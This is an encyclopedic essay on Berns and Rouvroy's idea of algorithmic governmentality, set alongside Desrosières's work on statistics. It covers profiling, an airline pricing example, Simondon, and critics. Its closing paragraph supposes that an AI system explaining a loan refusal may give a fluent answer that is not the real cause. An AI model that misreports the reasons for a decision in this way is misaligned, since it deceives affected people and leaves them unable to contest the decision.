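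French public statisticians have long thought of their work in this way. Desrosières (2012), in *Est-il bon, est-il méchant?* ("Is it good, is it wicked?"), borrows the historian Theodore Porter's idea that the weak can use statistics against the powerful. He also mentions campaigners who want governments to count environmental damage and women's unpaid work because they believe that whatever isn't counted is ignored. His posthumous book *Prouver et gouverner* (2014) goes further. Daoust, in *Compte rendu de Desrosières, Alain (2014), Prouver et gouverner*, reports that Desrosières held that putting two groups in the same table is already a political act. In his view, comparing black and white people invites the abolition of slavery, and comparing women and men invites votes for women. Benbouzid (2014), in *Quantifier pour transformer*, also reads the book as showing that statistics is a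 basic issue for democracy.

Desrosières tells of a young statistician who took a petition in defence of public statistics to a demonstration in 2009. She expected support, but marchers told her that her statistics only served to control them and make their working conditions worse. Desrosières thought they had a point, because governments had changed how they use numbers. Older official statistics, such as the price index, mostly affected people in large groups, for instance when wages rose with prices. Performance indicators, which spread in Britain in the 1980s and in France in the 2000s, directly affect the people they describe, who start adjusting their work to score well. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

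Desrosières and Berns largely agree about this last kind of number but disagree about the history. Berns sees continuity from Bodin's censor to Google, whereas Desrosières sees a break only a few decades ago. In *Prouver et gouverner*, Desrosières called Berns's idea of governing from reality an interesting intuition but a "bold shortcut". The criticism seems fair, because a census that helps to tax the rich and a ranking that makes hospitals compete can have very different effects, even if officials defend both as mere description.

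Desrosières also explains how people come to treat numbers as facts. He says that to quantify something, people must first agree on what counts as the same, and then measure it. Gross domestic product, unlike the height of Mont Blanc, did not exist until economists had agreed on what to include. People later forget the agreement and treat the figure as reality. But such an agreement need not be arbitrary. Daoust stresses that, for Desrosières, a statistic gains its neutral standing when people have settled its definition through legitimate democratic procedures.

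One of his examples is hard to reconcile with the idea that norms simply emerge from reality. When France reorganised its state budget around measurable objectives, the police and the gendarmerie, which share responsibility for road safety, both chose the same indicator, the proportion of drivers' alcohol tests that came back positive. The police wanted the proportion to rise and the gendarmes wanted it to fall. Either aim makes sense, since a higher figure may mean better-chosen checks and a lower one may mean fewer drunk drivers. Somebody therefore had to decide which aim to pursue, because the indicator alone did not determine it.

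People can also revolt against performance indicators. In 2009 French academics and health workers protested against the quantified evaluation of their work, and a movement called the Appel des appels brought them together. Yet Desrosières also cites the accounting scholar Peter Miller, who observed that criticism rarely discredits such indicators, because their makers always promise to improve them. University rankings have survived this way. This supports a more modest version of Berns's argument, in which people can revolt but their objections end up as advice for improving the rankings.

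Berns answers the objection only in part. With Frémineur, he repeats Desrosières's remark that data are not given, but made by people, at a cost and by convention. In a footnote, they also grant that the statistical practices they criticise can make discrimination visible. In the Ouishare interview, Berns says that people must decide together what personal data are for, and regrets that so many organisations rushed to outsource their handling of the 2018 European data protection rules instead of discussing them. But he doesn't explain when counting people helps them and when it only helps to steer them. The question also applies to his Renaissance sources, since without a register of property the poor could not have proved that the rich were escaping tax. In his article on poverty and the census, Berns treats the fair tax and the moral inspection as one project, and doesn't ask whether a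 state could have had the tax without the inspection.

Berns and Frémineur add that nobody ever debates the conventions behind the data. This may be true of the automated systems they are writing about, but not of official statistics. In 2007 a dispute broke out in France over the unemployment figures because officials had been manipulating the employment agency's files. Statisticians fought the manipulation, a trade union conference examined the figures, and the director of INSEE lost his post. The journalist Florence Aubenas later described one trick, in which the agency called jobseekers to a meeting, knowing that some would not come, and struck the absentees off the register so that recorded unemployment fell for a few days. People who knew how the agency produced the figure could say exactly what was wrong with it, and Berns associates this kind of dispute with law.

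## The work with Antoinette Rouvroy on government by algorithms

Berns studied automated data with Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal scholar and researcher at the University of Namur in Belgium. She had already written about genetics, privacy and the right to be forgotten. They set out their idea in three texts between 2009 and 2013.

Rouvroy and Berns (2009) already used the term "algorithmic governmentality" in *Le corps statistique* ("The statistical body"), and divided the process into collecting data, finding correlations and assigning profiles. By a "statistical body" they meant what remains of people once they are reduced to correlations, without regard to their intentions or even the causes of their actions. They also proposed three "meta-rights": to be forgotten, to disobey, and to account for one's actions in one's own words. A year later they noted that no legal text had ever laid down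 these rights, although law depends on the capacities behind them. A trial, for example, needs an accused person who can explain herself. They did not rule out that norms nobody can disobey might sometimes be legitimate, but they wanted democratic guarantees about who makes such norms and how.

Rouvroy and Berns (2010), in *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* ("The new statistical power"), compared this way of governing with those that Foucault had described. In the schools and barracks that Foucault studied, staff train people to fit the norm. Rouvroy and Berns saw this reversed, since the norm now keeps adjusting to what people do. They borrowed the word "dividual" from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze for a person whom the authorities handle as separate fragments of data and no longer as one individual with a history. They also wanted political scrutiny to begin when officials draw up research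 programmes, before anyone has built the systems. Their reason was that industrial companies headed the EU-funded consortia developing technology for observing people, and so were well placed to obtain rules that suited them.

*Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* ("Algorithmic governmentality and prospects of emancipation"; Rouvroy and Berns, 2013) gives the fullest description of the three steps and adds a long argument about relations. Rouvroy and Berns dedicated the article to the memory of Desrosières and acknowledged his suggestions, although he had not accepted all of Berns's history. They defined algorithmic governmentality as governing based on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of huge quantities of data, in order to model, anticipate and influence possible behaviour in advance.

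### A ticket to Pisa

One of their examples is a traveller in Brussels who wants to fly to Pisa in three days. They use it only for the last step, so the details below for the first two steps are added for illustration.

The process begins with collecting data. Governments gather it for security and to control spending, companies for marketing, and individuals post it themselves. Computers store it by default, usually before anyone has decided what it is for. When the traveller looks up the fare on an airline's website and sees €180, the site records her computer's address, the time and her departure date, as it does for every visitor. She doesn't mind, because each fact is trivial. Rouvroy and Berns observe that people abandon such traces more than they hand them over. She has hardly consented to the collection, though there is no theft for her to resist.

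The next step is data mining, the automated search for correlations. A traditional statistician would start with a hypothesis, for example that business travellers pay more, and collect figures to test it. Data-mining software produces the hypothesis from the data. Suppose it finds that visitors who want to leave within a few days, and who come back to the site within the hour, mostly buy even when the fare has gone up. The airline can use this correlation without knowing why it holds. Rouvroy and Berns do not object to correlations as such, but they ask scientists and politicians to keep questioning whether correlations are enough, to distinguish them from causes, and to watch for self-fulfilling predictions.

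The last step is action on behaviour. The traveller checks another airline, finds nothing cheaper and comes back half an hour later. The fare is now €230, because the site has profiled her as a "captive traveller", somebody who really needs the ticket. She concludes that the price is climbing fast and buys at once. If she had switched to another computer, she would have seen €180 again. The airline has changed what she sees without forcing her to do anything, and she has reacted to the alarm before she could consider whether she wanted the ticket at that price. Her purchase then becomes data for the next round.

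Rouvroy and Berns don't name the airline or describe a test. They say only that some travel sites were apparently already pricing this way. The story explains the mechanism well, but it isn't evidence of how common the practice was.

### The profile and the average man

The nineteenth-century Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet described society through the "average man", a figure with the average of every human quality. He also regarded this figure as an ideal, and wrote in 1836 that anyone with all its qualities would represent everything great, beautiful and good. Since no real person matches the average man, anyone can measure their distance from him and object to the comparison. A woman who learns that the average Belgian of her age has two children may feel odd, or may say that the average is irrelevant to her.

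A profile gives a person much less to object to, because it refers to no fixed average, changes with her next click and seems to fit her alone. The people who use profiles also no longer need to push unusual people back towards the middle. They want to avoid surprises, and someone with strange but predictable tastes causes them no trouble. Rouvroy and Berns remark that profiling looks perfectly democratic, since it treats the businessman and the cleaning lady alike and appears to need no categories of class, religion or origin.

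But the "captive traveller" profile is not really hers, because it covers everyone who shares a few traits, whatever their reasons for flying. Rouvroy and Berns say that the data lie below the level of the individual, as fragments that mean nothing separately, and that the profiles lie above it, as patterns across many people. Nobody consults the person in between, who could give reasons for what she does. Companies and officials deal instead with her "statistical double", which she has never seen.

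Berns and Rouvroy compare government by algorithms with older ways of governing, which all required a person to take some part. Confession depended on self-examination, and under the law people are legal subjects, who care about equal treatment and fair procedure. People could define themselves even against the average man. Profiling requires nothing from the person profiled, and its mistakes seldom discredit it. Officials who screen passengers for terrorists want to catch every real one, so they do not count a false alarm as a failure, however many innocent people they stop.

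Rouvroy and Berns argue that under government by algorithms, people get fewer occasions to stop, explain themselves and become someone they had not planned to be. They reject the conclusion that the individual is disappearing. On social networks, they say, many people make the production of a self their main occupation. They also reject the marketing claim that personalised services put the individual first, because a seller mostly adapts customers' desires to what is on offer.

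This is also why Rouvroy and Berns expected little from data protection. The European directive then in force protected people from decisions based solely on automated processing, but it covered only data about identifiable people, and profiling can work with anonymous data. They also worried about political choices that look like measurements. If an insurer charges each driver the exact cost of his own risk, the price looks objective, but the insurer has abandoned the sharing of risk that was the point of insurance. Here they extend the argument about governing from reality that Berns had made about the census.

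### Relations without disparity

Rouvroy and Berns think that this kind of government acts on relations rather than on persons. A piece of data links two things, such as a computer and a departure date, and data mining connects these links to one another. The airline then alters the relation between the traveller and the fare.

Government by algorithms deals with relations and does without fixed persons or classes. This seems to fit the philosophy of Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of the twentieth century, and his readers might welcome it. Simondon started from relations and asked how individuals come about, a process he called individuation, whereas philosophers had usually started from finished individuals and then asked how they were related. In his view, a person and a group take shape together, through their relations with each other and with their surroundings.

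It also seems to fit the ideas of Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) they used the rhizome, an underground stem that spreads in all directions without a trunk, as an image for connections with no centre or hierarchy. They meant it to fight the hierarchies of their time. Profiles also connect anything with anything, with no "normal man" at the top.

Rouvroy and Berns reply that the resemblance is superficial, because both philosophies require a disparity that algorithmic government removes. Simondon called this disparity "disparation", a term he took from the study of vision. Each eye receives a slightly different flat image, and a person resolves the mismatch by seeing depth, which neither image contains. Simondon thought that new things arise in this way, from a tension between realities of different orders, and that nobody can deduce the result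 beforehand from what was possible. But software can compare things only after somebody has turned them all into data of one kind. Rouvroy and Berns conclude that this conversion removes the tension, and with it the chance of something new.

Suppose the traveller wants to go to Pisa to make peace with her brother after years of silence. Their quarrel, her savings and the airline's need to fill its seats are quite different kinds of realities. To decide whether to go, she may have to call him or ask a friend for money, and either conversation could change what she wants. In the airline's data, all this appears only as one quantity, the likelihood that she will pay €50 more.

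Rouvroy and Berns have further doubts about calling such relations emancipating. Twenty profiles make a person multiple in a sense, but they include no one else, since all of them refer back to her own tastes and risks. Offers reach her before she has formed a wish. The systems also try to exclude unforeseen events, from which individuation would have to start. Rouvroy and Berns accept that the old hierarchy has gone, and they call this a liberation, though not freedom in the strong sense. They want to save "the common", a space in which people who do not coincide are obliged to address one another. They admit that they have not resolved the questions they raise.

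This half of the article is harder to assess than the description of the three steps. Putting different things into one format does not by itself remove the difference between them. A hospital can store a patient's blood pressure and her complaints in the same database, and a doctor can still notice that the two conflict. The argument also depends on the claim that institutions will act on the database and stop listening to the patient. That may be true of an airline's pricing system, but it is a fact about how people use data, and Simondon's philosophy cannot establish it.

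### Who gets the credit

Sources disagree about whether algorithmic governmentality is Rouvroy's concept alone or one she shares with Berns. Rouvroy discussed it in Paris on 7 October 2014 at a seminar run by the philosopher Bernard Stiegler. The introduction to the published version, *Le régime de vérité numérique* (Rouvroy and Stiegler 2015), describes it as Rouvroy's term, while citing the joint article. In the English translation, *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler 2016), the same sentence reads "what she called with Thomas Berns". The University of Namur's online record of the 2013 article lists Rouvroy as its only author, although both names are on the title page.

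Credit for the term seems to belong to both Berns and Rouvroy, since it already appears in the article they published together in 2009. Rouvroy later developed it in her own talks and articles, which is probably why some people attribute it to her alone.

Who contributed which part can only be inferred. Rouvroy and Berns cite Berns's book on statistics for the idea of governing from reality, and earlier work by Rouvroy for privacy, forgetting and "intelligent" environments, which suggests that they divided the work according to their previous research. Disobedience doesn't fit this pattern, because it is very important in Berns's account of law, but in 2013 they referred readers to Rouvroy on the subject. The notes don't indicate who brought in Simondon.

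### Objections and replies

Rouvroy and Berns expected the objection that norms do not emerge from data by themselves, since engineers write the software and clients pay for it. They agree that machines carry their designers' intentions and serve somebody's demand, but say they chose instead to study how profiling connects cases without reference to a general norm. This choice leaves out the purpose of profiling and who is responsible for it. If an airline uses profiling to find customers who would pay more, it has a purpose from the start, and people can complain to the company.

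People also notice profiling and work around it. Even in the Pisa story, the traveller can defeat the airline by changing computers. In 2010, Rouvroy and Berns went as far as calling collective protest against profiles "unthinkable", because people who share a profile belong to no recognised group and don't know one another. This is too strong, since once a newspaper has explained the trick, passengers can demand a law against it without knowing who else the airline classed as captive.

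The 2013 article contains two partial replies. The first is Berns's point about revolt, that a departure from the norm only helps to improve it. That may well be so, but the traveller has still saved €50. The second concerns members of the "Quantified Self" movement, who measure their own sleep, steps or diet and think hard about the results. Rouvroy and Berns answer that such people have chosen a norm and know what it is, whereas most people have no relation at all to their statistical double. Rouvroy and Berns nevertheless recommend that people learn, even at a technical level, how far this double differs from them, which they would not do if they thought resistance was hopeless.

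A sceptic could also say that Rouvroy and Berns overstate what algorithms achieve. In 2009 they replied that such systems have much the same power whether or not their predictions are valid. For some purposes they are right. A bank that trusts a bad model still refuses the loan, and the applicant still has nobody to argue with. But they also claim that these systems make disobedience ever more improbable and shut out the unforeseen, and a system that predicts badly can do neither. They frequently write "seem" and "appear", so it is often unclear whether they are describing how algorithms work or how their promoters present them. In a later talk, printed in Rouvroy and Stiegler, Rouvroy distinguished more carefully between what data scientists do, which includes a great deal of cleaning and sorting, and an "ideology" of big data in which facts speak for themselves.

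Collomb (2016), in *Pour un concept technologique de trace numérique* ("For a technological concept of the digital trace"), admires the analysis but objects to presenting the conversion of the world into data as a story in which people lose their world, along with disparity, the common and the bases of emancipation. Collomb compares this with the "end of the world" discourses that the Brazilian scholars Déborah Danowski and Eduardo Viveiros de Castro have studied. In such stories only humans have a world to lose, and Collomb would rather count computers among the world's members. Digital traces, Collomb argues, are differences in voltage that no human can perceive. They exist because machines need them, and they accompany an action without copying it.

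This is a fair criticism of tone, though a gloomy description may still be correct. The point about copies is more damaging to the idea that data fit reality perfectly, but Rouvroy and Berns mostly treat that fit as an illusion with real effects. In her 2014 talk, Rouvroy had already moved away from describing the loss as complete. She listed things that escape digitisation and where resistance can start: past projects that nobody carried out, what people may yet do, and human responses such as pity, which she thought a robot judge would lack. These are her views, and Berns did not take part in the talk.

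Collomb also quotes a 2014 blog post by Philippe Aigrain, a French computer scientist and campaigner. Aigrain credited the concept with giving a name to what is common to Google's role as an intermediary, the policing of intentions and the management of individual health risks. But he cautioned in the title against throwing out algorithmic reason along with algorithmic governmentality.

### The argument in 2026

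In April 2026 the website Foucault News posted an extract from Liz Carey-Libbrecht's English translation of the article, Rouvroy and Berns (2013), *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*. One passage links the concept to Foucault's "security apparatuses", arrangements that mainly keep people and goods circulating rather than limit their movement. The airline is an example, since it wants the traveller to fly and adjusts only the terms.

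In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) approach the same problem from the side of the state. They argue that a government needs both the ability to control algorithmic systems and a legitimate basis for using them. They point out that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. They also defend a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human being must remain answerable, however capable the systems become. This resembles the meta-right to give an account of oneself, except that the official must give the account, rather than the person affected by the decision. They add that a state fails the public if it declines to use a system that would clearly help. Rouvroy and Berns allowed in 2009 that the same techniques could serve emancipating purposes, but they offered no way of telling which uses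 would.

Berns returned to automated data in his 2018 article with Frémineur on transparency, and in 2021 he and Reigeluth published their introduction to the ethics of communication. Both works appeared before chatbots came into general use. The joint texts with Rouvroy concern systems that sort people and adjust their surroundings without using language. Someone refused a loan can now ask an AI system for the reason and receive a fluent answer, so the claim that this kind of government dispenses with language needs revising. But the answer may not give the real cause of the refusal, in which case the applicant is no better able to contest the decision.
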